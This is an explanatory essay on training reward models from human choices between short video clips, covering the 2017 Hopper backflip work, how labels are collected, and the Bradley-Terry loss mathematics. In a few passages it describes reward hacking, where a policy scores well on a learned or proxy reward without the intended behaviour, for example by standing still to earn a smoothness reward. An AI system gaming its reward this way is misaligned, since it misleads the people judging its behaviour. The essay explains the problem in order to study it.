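# Learning a reward for style and aesthetics from human choices between pairs of clips

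## Why people choose between clips instead of writing a reward

Learning a reward from human choices lets people train a machine when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down what makes it good. People repeatedly watch two short video clips and pick the better one. A program fits a scoring function to their picks, and a learning system then practises until its behaviour scores well. In the method's best-known demonstration, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published videos in June 2017 of a simulated one-legged robot that had learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices.

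The robot's name is Hopper, and it exists only inside a physics simulator, in two dimensions. Farama's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the simulation, lists its parts: a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three hinges between them. Someone who wants to train such a robot ordinarily writes a formula that turns its position and speed at each moment into a number, and lets the robot practise until the numbers add up to a lot. The researchers did this for the backflip too, as a comparison. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, gives their formula in a footnote:

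`reward = backroll * (1.0 + 0.3*height + 0.1*vel_act + 0.05*backslide)`

- `backroll` is the speed at which the torso turns backwards, in radians per second.
- `height` is the height of the torso, in metres.
- `vel_act` takes the torque at each joint, multiplies it by the speed at which that joint is turning, and adds up the three results. It is large when the motors push hard in the direction the joints are already moving, so it roughly measures the power going into the movement.
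- `backslide` is the speed at which the whole body travels backwards.

Since `backroll` multiplies everything else, a robot that is not turning backwards gets no reward. The other terms are bonuses, and the one for height is modest. Ignoring the last two terms, the reward per unit of backward turning is 1.375 when Hopper's torso is at its starting height of 1.25 metres, and 1.6 at two metres, about 16% more. So the formula mostly measures how far the robot has turned. It has no term for the landing or for the shape of the body in the air.

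The researchers spent two hours on this formula, and it does make the robot flip. But they called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained from human choices, which took one person less than an hour. That judgment needs some caution, because the same small group wrote the formula, chose between the clips and compared the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the post, says that the authors did the choosing for the backflip themselves. Their evidence for the difference in elegance is a pair of animations shown side by side, and a third hour of work on the formula might have narrowed the gap.

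### The terms and the loop

A *policy* is the part of a learning system that chooses what to do next. Hopper's policy takes in the body's current positions and speeds and outputs three torques. A *reward* is a number given to each step of behaviour, and reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the sum of these numbers. The backflip formula is a hand-written reward. A *reward model* also gives each step a number, but it is a function, usually a neural network, that a program fits to human choices. A *clip* is a short video of behaviour, one to two seconds long in the 2017 work. A *comparison* is one person's verdict on two clips (the first, the second or a tie), and a *labeller* is the person who gives it.

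The policy begins by moving at random. A program cuts pairs of clips from the footage and shows them to the labeller, whose choices go into a growing database. The program fits the reward model to that database, so that the clips the labeller preferred tend to get a higher total reward than the ones they rejected. Meanwhile, the policy trains against the reward model as it would against a hand-written reward. As the policy improves, it produces movements that nobody has seen yet. The labeller compares clips of those too, and the program uses the new choices to correct the reward model. In practice, all these steps run at the same time.

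The labeller could in principle score the robot directly, without a reward model, but there is far too much to watch. Hopper's policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The labeller compared 900 pairs of clips, each clip one to two seconds long, for a total of half an hour to an hour of footage. That is roughly a hundredth of what the robot did, so the reward model had to score the rest. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's companion post, describes another benefit of learning the goal separately from the behaviour that achieves it. A person who keeps watching while the policy trains can spot unwanted behaviour and correct it.

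### Why style resists a formula

OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and people who make images for a living had run into the same problem earlier. *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) describes a program that generates animated smoke from 12 numerical settings. The settings interact, so a small adjustment to one can change the look of the smoke in uneven and surprising ways, and even the developers found them hard to set. Yet a user who has no idea what the settings do can tell when the smoke "looks right". The program therefore showed a gallery of animations, recorded which ones the user preferred, and used those preferences to decide what to show next, so users could express their taste without having to work out the settings.

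Movement is also harder to score because grace depends mostly on how the motion unfolds over time, while Hopper's formula scores one instant after another. It matters when the rotation starts relative to the jump, whether the leg straightens in time to land, and what the robot does between flips. An engineer can write conditions like these into a reward, in stages, but has to decide beforehand which of them matter and how much weight to give each. A labeller can judge the whole clip without making those decisions.

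Some of this advantage is lost in the reward model. The one that Christiano and colleagues fitted assigns a reward to each step from the current observation and action, so a judgment about two seconds of movement has to be divided among single steps. (In Hopper, the observation includes speeds, so even a single step carries some information about movement.) Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch badly hurts learning in methods of this kind, because the policy relies on estimates for single steps when the labels only apply to longer segments. Their own method trains the policy on whole segments.

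The usual alternative is to reward something measurable that tends to accompany style, but a policy can easily score well on such a stand-in without the style. If the reward is for smoothness, a robot can earn all of it by standing still. Hopper's standard reward for hopping forwards depends on staying upright and on forward speed, with a small deduction for large torques, so a lopsided gait scores as well as a good-looking one if it is equally fast and no more strenuous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern. When a designer adds intermediate rewards to help a policy learn, they are often for things that usually go together with the goal but have no value of their own, and the policy can learn to collect these rewards without reaching the goal.

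A good objection is that people can write a reward for a backflip. The footnote to OpenAI's own post contains one that works, although Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours. Language models have since written them too. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the robot's body and an instruction in plain English, and it wrote reward code for the same backflip on the same Hopper. The policy trained on this code succeeded in all 100 test runs. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, a system in which a language model drafts a reward and revises it using the training statistics. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

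However, these results measure only success. Xie and colleagues watched videos of the 100 runs and agreed on whether each was a backflip, but this doesn't show whether any of them looked good. A person still had to give feedback when the instruction left room for taste. When the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, the first policy made it lie the wrong way up for the user. The user typed a sentence about which way the torso should face, the language model rewrote the reward, and the next policy got it right. This works well when viewers can describe the fault, but they can't give this kind of feedback if they can only tell which of two clips looks better.

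### When showing the machine does not work

Another way to avoid writing a formula is to demonstrate the behavior. A program can copy a person's demonstrations or infer a reward that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Neither is much use for Hopper, which has one leg, no arms and three hinges, because a person can't demonstrate what a good backflip looks like on that body. Christiano and colleagues give robots with very non-human shapes as their example of where demonstrations fail.

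*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives an even clearer example, a swarm of robots. The engineer knows how the swarm as a whole should behave, but not what reward an individual robot should get, let alone how to demonstrate its part. The engineer can still watch two attempts and rank them.

People who can demonstrate a task may still demonstrate a style they do not want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. On a later day, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. The researchers changed the scenery to disguise each student's own driving and did not say which style was theirs. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever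 style they believed was theirs, though this belief bore little relation to how they had actually driven. The study was small and used only young drivers in a simulator. Still, a car that copied these students faithfully would have driven less defensively than many of them wanted, and the researchers learned this only by asking them to judge the ride.

A system that imitates a person also struggles to do better than that person. Judging takes less skill than performing, so learning from comparisons does not have the same limit. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined by first training the policy on demonstrations and then refining it with human feedback.

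### Where the method came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's choice between two things depends on a noisy comparison of their hidden values. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version of this idea that Christiano and colleagues later used for their reward model. The gap between two clips' total rewards predicts how likely the labeller is to choose one over the other, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

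According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently brought the idea of learning from preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank a robot's performance against others, then used the rankings to construct the next candidate policy. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) used label ranking, a technique for learning to put a set of options in order. A year later, the *APRIL* algorithm used a more careful method to select its questions, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment.

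Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their 2017 work follows the same basic approach as *APRIL*, but they applied it at a larger scale. The earlier continuous problems had four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The new problems had dozens of degrees of freedom, and a neural network replaced the weighted sum. Labellers compared clips of a second or two instead of ranking complete performances. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier studies, with less than ten times the human effort.

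Researchers next applied the method to language models, where it got its present name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and played a decisive part in making the models' output fit what people wanted. They then applied it to image generators. Work on simulated robots also continued, and in 2026 Taranovic and colleagues were still testing new versions of the method on walking and handling objects.

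In each of these settings, a learned reward replaces a person's judgement, and it may not capture what the person was judging. A labeller may have chosen clips for their grace, while the reward model learned a simpler feature that happened to accompany grace in the clips it was trained on. Training a policy to maximise the reward then favours whatever scores highest, including movements no labeller has ever watched. The reward can keep rising even as the behaviour becomes something the labellers would like less if asked again. Researchers usually call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

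## Collecting comparisons of short clips

Most of the labellers in the 2017 experiments were contractors who did not know the robots or the method. A web page showed them two clips of the same robot or the same Atari video game. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues report that an answer took three to five seconds on average, and that each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each robot task used 700 answers, and each Atari game used 5,500. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

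### From the key press to the database

The program stores the two clips together with a pair of numbers, which record how the labeller's preference divides between them.

| Answer | Stored as | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First clip | (1, 0) | Raises the first clip's total reward relative to the second's |
| Second clip | (0, 1) | Raises the second clip's total reward relative to the first's |
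| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | Pulls the two totals together |
| Can't tell | Nothing | None, because the program discards the pair |

Labellers choose a tie when they judge two clips to be equally good, and "can't tell" when they are unable to compare them. For one of the 2017 tasks, balancing a pendulum upright, the instructions told contractors to expect many ties between pendulums that had fallen over, and many "can't tells" when a pendulum was off the side of the screen.

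Later projects have offered viewers different answer options. *HumanTracker* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots that reproduce recorded movements, offers "Similar" and "Cannot compare" alongside the two choices, and also leaves "Cannot compare" out of training. *Triangular Resampling for Long-Horizon Motion Generation* (2026) evaluates computer-generated human movement and makes viewers choose A or B, so a viewer who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded like any other choice.

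*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) describes a faster way to collect comparisons. Labellers saw four animated figures at once and usually picked the best, which gave three comparisons, one between the winner and each of the others. About 18,000 questions produced more than 52,000 comparisons. Labellers could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but the researchers left those answers out of their later experiments, so they did not train their reward model on ties.

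An interface can also ask how much better one item is. Lambert's textbook on language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a plain choice before fitting the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference.

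A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a labeller supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. What each clip shows and which pairs the labeller sees therefore matter a good deal.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. It probably learned less per frame because each choice between longer clips applies to more frames.

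Clip length also affects how long labellers take. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Above a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that second range, which were 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. The policy trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level of the game Q\*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of that game may be confusing and hard to judge.

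Single frames did much worse than clips on the robot tasks, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. The labels in this test were synthetic, meaning that a program generated them from each task's known reward. The program didn't have to interpret the pictures, so single frames did worse because each comparison gave too little information about the reward. Human labellers would also have had difficulty judging movement from a still.

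A 1.5-second clip can show posture, jerkiness, a sliding foot, or an arm and a leg moving out of step, but it shows much less about rhythm. At 120 beats a minute, a four-beat bar lasts two seconds, so a labeller might see a dancer hit one beat but could not tell whether the dancer keeps time.

A short clip can also leave out the build-up to a movement or the recovery from it. Clips start at arbitrary moments, so one may open with the robot already in the air, after the crouch that launched it. If the robot stumbles just after the clip ends, the stumble does not count against the clip. The contractors were told to judge only what they saw and, for the games, that it did not matter how the player had got into its situation. That makes sense for scoring a game, but a viewer judging style may care a great deal about how a movement began.

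Other clips will contain the crouch and the stumble, so the reward model can learn from those that the crouch is good and the stumble is bad. Learning how two moments affect each other is harder if no labeller ever sees both, for example that a slow start made a fast finish look good.

Effort is also hard to judge from video, because a movement that strains a robot's motors may look as easy as one that doesn't. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' standard rewards because a viewer can't see torque directly.

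Evaluations of finished systems often use longer clips. *Motion-Omni* (2026), which generates speech and gestures together, had viewers compare responses of four to ten seconds and others of ten seconds or more. *Triangular Resampling for Long-Horizon Motion Generation* is about sustained movement, and its example comparison video comes from the 60-second mark. These viewers were ranking a handful of systems, so nobody had to work out which moment of a clip led to each choice. A reward model used for training does have to work that out, so lengthening the clips to show more style makes each choice harder to learn from.

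### Why labellers compare instead of scoring

Labellers could instead give each clip a score, say from one to five. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience, without figures.

The researchers tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from total rewards. They fitted one model to synthetic comparisons and another to the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information than a comparison. This is probably because the rewards varied a lot in size. A model fitted to totals has to reproduce those sizes, while a model fitted to comparisons mostly has to get the order right. On the Atari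 games, where the researchers had reduced rewards essentially to plus, minus or zero, the two methods gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better. The test used perfect scores, so it doesn't show how well people can score clips.

Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, tested pairwise comparisons against ratings with 130 people recruited online. The participants watched short videos of an avatar that gestured as it spoke. Each person judged the same material both ways, choosing which of two videos had the more human-like movements and rating each video from one to five. The two methods ranked the videos similarly, but participants were slightly faster and agreed with one another more when comparing. Some of the time saved may have come from the interface, because participants could play both videos at once when comparing but had to watch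 them one at a time when rating.

Comparisons had a clearer advantage over ratings for art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts rated every painting from one to five on qualities such as brush technique and composition, then compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's *W* (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as "artistic conception".

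Comparisons still produced steadier rankings than ratings when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments, so the advantage did not come only from the experts having made about 12 times as many comparisons. It probably arose because people use rating scales differently, so that one expert's three is another's four. A comparison does not depend on how each expert uses the scale. The study supports using comparisons for matters of taste, but it tested only paintings and so provides no evidence about movement.

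Comparisons produce an order but no fixed scale. To place the paintings on a scale from one to five, Zhao and colleagues had to use the ratings on which the experts agreed most. The missing scale matters less for training a policy, which only requires knowing which behaviour is better. But it also means that the clip with the highest reward may still be poor. Lambert makes the same point about language models, where the preferred answer may only be the less incorrect one.

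### What labellers are told to look for

The 2017 instructions told contractors to "select the one in which better things happen" and explained what counted as better for each task. For the two-legged Cheetah, "the robot should move to the right as fast as possible". For Hopper, moving to the right was also the first priority, but if the two clips were about equal on that, contractors chose the one in which the robot's centre was higher. Before comparing clips from a game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

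These goals are measurable, and the simulator already calculated a reward for nearly the same things, so the researchers could check their results against the true reward. In most of the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers came close to those trained on the true reward, and human answers were between 50% and 100% as useful as synthetic ones. However, each task had only one human-labelled run, and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the eight tasks. This is good evidence that the method can recover a known goal from people's choices, but the experiment did not test whether it can learn their taste.

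The instructions for judging Ant, a four-legged robot, required contractors to put standing upright ahead of speed, and their choices trained a significantly better policy than synthetic labels did. The original reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The person who writes the instructions can therefore change what the robot learns without comparing any clips.

Subjective qualities such as grace can't be specified by an instruction as simple as "move to the right", so researchers tend to describe their parts or list what spoils them. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* asked labellers to choose the movement that was most natural, visually pleasing and free of artifacts. The guidelines included video examples of faults to reject, such as jittering, sliding feet, twisted limbs and a hand passing through a leg. *RoboGesture* (2026), which generates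 gestures for humanoid robots, splits the judgment into separate questions, including one about rhythm, which asks whether the accents, starts and pauses of the movement match the speech. This makes viewers pay attention to timing, which they might overlook if asked only for an overall preference.

Ten of the labellers working from the list of faults independently answered the same 312 questions, and any two gave the same answer about 90% of the time. All ten agreed on 82% of the questions, although each question had six possible answers. In the full dataset, labellers answered "all good" or "all bad" only 2.3% of the time.

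The labellers may have agreed more closely about these animations than people generally agree about beauty. They had studied the same guidelines and passed a pilot test. During the main labelling, an expert checked a sample from each batch, and the whole batch was relabelled unless the match was above 90%. Many of the animations also had obvious faults, and it is easier to agree that a leg is bending the wrong way than on which of two walks without faults is more elegant. The study had no group working without the guidelines, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from them.

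Some differences remained even among these labellers. When the researchers refitted the reward model on some labellers' choices and tested it on the choices of others, its accuracy fell from 85% to 80%. They attribute the drop to disagreement between labellers.

Movement also seems to be harder to judge than appearance. In *Animation2Code* (2026), AI models tried to reproduce animations by writing code, and three or four people compared each pair of attempts with the original. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.81 for appearance and 0.73 for movement. These people were judging accuracy rather than taste, because they had an original to check against. I would expect even lower agreement about movement without one.

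### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest method is to pick pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues tried to make better use of the labeller's time by fitting three reward models to resampled versions of the same data. For every pair they showed the labeller, they drew ten candidates. They used each model to predict the winner of every candidate pair, then chose the pairs on which the predictions differed most. A label is less likely to improve the models if their predictions already match.

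Selecting clips by disagreement did not reliably help. When the researchers compared it with random choice, it made performance worse on some tasks. They had described it as a crude approximation from the start, and said that the program should ideally estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues later found that it was no better than random choice in their Atari experiments and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they went back to picking clips at random.

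Neither paper establishes why choosing pairs by model disagreement can hurt. The 2017 comparison used synthetic labels, so confused labellers can't be the reason. Perhaps the models disagree most about unusual moments, and too many of those give a distorted picture of what the policy normally does. Human labellers may also find the pairs that divide the models hardest to judge.

When two clips show the same content, the labeller's choice depends more on how well the figure moves, which is what a reward for style needs to learn. In the 2017 experiments, the two clips generally began from different situations, so one robot might be in mid-jump while the other had just landed. A labeller could prefer the better situation instead of the better movement. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* avoids much of this problem by generating all four animations from the same description,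 such as "walk" or "throw". *HumanTracker* pairs two control programs' attempts at the same recorded movement.

Another option is to compare new behaviour with old. Ibarz and colleagues did something similar at the start of training. They paired each of the policy's early clips with one from a human expert's demonstration and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. These labels helped in three games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human demonstrations were poor.

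During training, Ibarz and colleagues took both clips in a pair from the same round, so labellers did not directly compare the policy's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* made that comparison to check the results. A new group of viewers compared animations from different stages of training and increasingly preferred the later ones. This tests progress more directly than the learned reward does, because people judge whether they like the new behaviour better.

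### Why labelling continues during training

Collecting all the comparisons at the beginning would be easier, but labellers would then be comparing clips of falls, and the reward model would learn little about a good backflip. Its errors on later behaviour could steer the policy towards something nobody wanted.

Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest as it improved. The labelling rate fell to half its initial value after two million frames and to a third after four million. The early labels provided a usable reward for the start of training, and the later ones corrected that reward as new behaviour appeared. For the Atari games, the program kept only the most recent 3,000 labels so that old clips would not outweigh new ones. Ibarz and colleagues used a similar schedule, with 500 labels at the start and up to 6,300 during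 training.

Developers of language models also collect preferences in rounds, using answers from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert gives the example of Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. He considers such fresh data important but acknowledges that the need for it is not well documented.

The difficulty is that people have to be available throughout training. When one contractor did not follow the usual schedule, progress on Hopper became irregular. On the Atari games, contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason human labels often did slightly worse than synthetic ones.

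Some recent work on walking robots replaces the labellers with a pretrained model, which is available at any time. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to compare recorded states of a simulated four-legged robot, following written instructions about speed, stability and smoothness. The reward model then learns the preferences of whoever wrote the instructions, as the language model interprets them. When GPT-5-mini had to give a single overall verdict, it agreed with an expert's hand-written reward on only 63% of pairs.

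## Fitting the reward model to the choices

A program divides a judgment about a whole clip among its steps by treating the reward at each step as an unknown number and summing these numbers over the clip. It then adjusts the numbers until the totals predict which clips the labellers chose.

### From step rewards to a predicted choice

For a robot, the reward model's input at each step is the observation `o` (the body's positions and speeds) and the action `a` (the torques), and its output is a single number, `r(o, a)`. For the Atari games, the input is the last four screen images. The total reward of clip A is the sum over its `k` steps:

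`R(A) = r(o1, a1) + r(o2, a2) + ... + r(ok, ak)`

A 1.5-second robot clip in the work of Christiano and colleagues had between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task. The totals of two clips then give the probability that a labeller prefers A to B:

`P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))`

Here `exp(x)` means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to clips. Dividing the top and bottom by `exp(R(A))` gives a more convenient form:

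`P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(R(A) - R(B))))`

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the totals. It equals 0.5 when the gap is zero and rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve as the gap grows.

Suppose the rewards for clip A's steps add up to 1.2 and those for clip B's add up to 0.2. The gap is 1, `exp(-1)` is 0.368, and the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is 1/1.368, or 0.731. A gap of 2 would give 0.881 and a gap of 3 would give 0.953. Totals of 101.2 and 100.2 would give 0.731 again, because the probability depends only on the gap.

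Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the logistic curve follows from a noisy comparison between hidden values. The result is exactly the formula above if the random errors in those values follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and Thurstone's model if they follow the ordinary bell curve. With suitable scaling, the two models' predictions never differ by more than about one percentage point, so they are about equally accurate. A good reason to prefer the logistic version is that its formula and gradient are easy to compute.

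A plain sum also ignores order, so a stumble at the start of a clip counts the same as one at the end. Christiano and colleagues say that weighting the steps by time would also have been reasonable.

### The loss for one comparison

The program now needs a measure of how badly a prediction misses the recorded label. It uses the cross-entropy loss:

`loss = -[m1 * ln P(A over B) + m2 * ln P(B over A)]`

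Here `m1` and `m2` are the two numbers stored with the label, such as (1, 0) for A, and `ln` is the natural logarithm. In the example, the loss is -ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller chose A and -ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the labeller chose B. The program adds up the losses of all the comparisons and looks for the network weights that make the sum small, which are the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

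The formula has no separate probability for a tie, so a tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Even a perfect prediction of a tie therefore has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If 40% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.277.

Ibarz and colleagues used this floor to check how well their reward models fitted the synthetic labels. In some games the loss came close to the floor. In the driving game Enduro the loss was more than four times as high as the floor, yet the policy learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two similar clips can differ by one point, and in those cases the labelling program picked a winner instead of recording a tie. The reward model missed these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. When many labels depend on such small differences, a high loss is a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness.

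### What one comparison changes

To lower the loss, the program has to know how it responds to each step's reward. Write `P` for P(A over B) and `d` for the gap R(A) - R(B). The slope of the logistic function is P(1 - P), so the slope of ln P is 1 - P, and the slope of ln(1 - P) is -P. Putting these into the loss, and using the fact that `m1` and `m2` add up to 1, gives:

`slope of the loss with respect to d = P - m1`

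Each step's reward enters its clip's total once, with a weight of one. Raising any step of A by a small amount therefore raises `d` by that amount, and raising any step of B lowers it by the same amount. The slope is P - m1 for every step of A and m1 - P for every step of B. The program moves against the slope, which produces these pushes in the example:

| Label | Loss | Push on every step of A | Push on every step of B |
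|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.313 | +0.269 | -0.269 |
| B | 1.313 | -0.731 | +0.731 |
| Tie | 0.813 | -0.231 | +0.231 |

The less probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, the more that choice changes the rewards. But every step of the chosen clip gets the same push. If the labeller chose A for its graceful landing, the clumsy take-off in the same clip also gets +0.269, so one comparison can't show which moment was graceful.

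Several overlapping comparisons can show which part of a clip the labeller preferred. Suppose a labeller prefers a clip of a tight spin and a soft landing to a clip of plain hopping. The program raises the rewards for both the spin and the landing. The labeller then compares a tight spin followed by hopping with plain hopping, and calls it a tie. The spin must be worth about as much as hopping, so the landing probably decided the first comparison. Because people answer inconsistently, the program needs many such pairs to separate the two rewards.

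One network computes the reward for every step, so changing its weights to raise the reward for one soft landing also raises it for others that look similar. When both clips in a pair contain the same kind of moment, the increase from the chosen clip and the decrease from the rejected clip largely cancel. Over hundreds of comparisons, the network learns to give higher rewards to moments that appear more often in chosen clips than in rejected ones.

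There is some evidence that, in practice, reward models can learn roughly how much reward a passage of play deserves but assign some of it to the wrong moments. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true game score over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps. With synthetic labels, the two generally matched better over the longer stretches.

In theory, this need not matter. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who follow the logistic formula and make unlimited comparisons between complete sequences of behaviour. Their choices determine the total reward of every sequence, up to a constant added to every total. The rewards of single steps may remain ambiguous, but the best policy depends only on the totals.

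For example, a reward model could add a bonus of 1 whenever the robot enters a crouch and subtract it when the robot leaves. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, a complete performance that passes through the crouch would have the same total reward as it would without the bonus. A short clip that ends in the crouch would keep the bonus, so comparisons of such clips would help expose the error. With only a few hundred comparisons, some misplaced reward is likely to remain. A policy that is still learning may then favor the crouch, even if the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

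### Allowing for careless answers

The logistic formula assigns almost no probability to mistakes on easy pairs. At a reward gap of 10, it gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen. A labeller who occasionally presses the wrong arrow key will choose the worse clip far more often than that, however obvious the answer is.

Such a slip would do a lot of damage. Its loss would be 10.0, as much as 32 correct answers at a gap of 1, and the program would distort the rewards to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Ibarz and colleagues write the correction out:

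`P' = 0.9 * P + 0.05`

The 0.05 is half of the 10%, because a random answer picks each clip half the time. The corrected probability `P'` replaces `P` in the loss and always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. A mistaken label at a gap of 10 now costs about 3.0, and no label can cost more than that. The effect on the pushes is even larger. The table gives the figures for a labeller who chose the clip with the lower total:

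| Gap between the totals | Loss without correction | Loss with correction | Push without correction | Push with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Without the correction, the push from a label that contradicts the reward model grows with the gap until it is close to 1. With the correction, such a label has almost no effect when the gap is very large. This also applies to correct labels when the model is badly wrong. If the model has given a clumsy clip a lead of 10, a single correct label will barely reduce it.

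The assumption that labellers guess 10% of the time implies a 5% mistake rate on easy pairs, because half of all guesses are right. That is at the low end of the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed among their human labellers. When they deliberately mislabelled synthetic comparisons, rates of that size had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes about style are harder to count because there is no game score to check the answers against.

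### The constant that equal-length clips hide

Adding the same number to every step's reward changes none of the predictions. If each step gains 2 and both clips have 30 steps, both totals rise by 60 and the difference between them stays the same. The constant therefore can't be learned from the comparisons.

The constant doesn't change which policy is best if all the robot's attempts, or episodes, have the same number of steps, because it adds the same amount to each episode's total reward. If episodes can end early, a different constant can make the robot try to end an episode quickly instead of prolonging it, or the reverse.

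Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with a small grid in which each step towards a goal scores -1. A five-step route totals -5 and a 20-step route totals -20, so the best policy takes the short route. Adding 2 to every step makes the short route total +5 and the long one +20, so the best policy avoids the goal and keeps collecting points. Both rewards fit any set of comparisons between equal-length clips equally well. In Knox and colleagues' grid experiments, models fitted this way did "catastrophically poorly" without a stopgap solution, with both human and synthetic labels.

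The same thing could happen to a robot learning backflips if a fall ended the episode. With a low constant, most steps would have negative rewards, so the robot could limit its total penalty by falling immediately. With a high constant, it could earn a high total reward by standing still and not risking a flip.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings. The standard simulations stop when the robot falls over, but theirs continued and penalized the fall, and the system had to learn that penalty like any other part of the goal. Their stated reason, however, was that an early ending would have revealed information about the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that the undetermined constant may partly explain why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research.

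Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, because it is added ten more times in a 30-step clip than in a 20-step clip. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons between stretches of any length, including single steps and empty stretches, determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula exactly. In practice, comparisons with empty stretches would require a labeller to decide whether a second of standing still is better than nothing, and it is hard to see what they could base the answer on.

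### Why the scale depends on consistency

The labels don't determine the size of the rewards independently either. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a more general formula with a rationality coefficient, `b`, which represents how reliably the labeller picks the better clip:

`P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b * (R(A) - R(B))))`

The usual formula sets `b` to 1. Doubling every reward and halving `b` leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, a reward gap of 1 with `b` at 1 gives a probability of 0.731, and so does a gap of 2 with `b` at 0.5. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the scale of the rewards can't be separated from `b` without a calibration reward whose values are already known.

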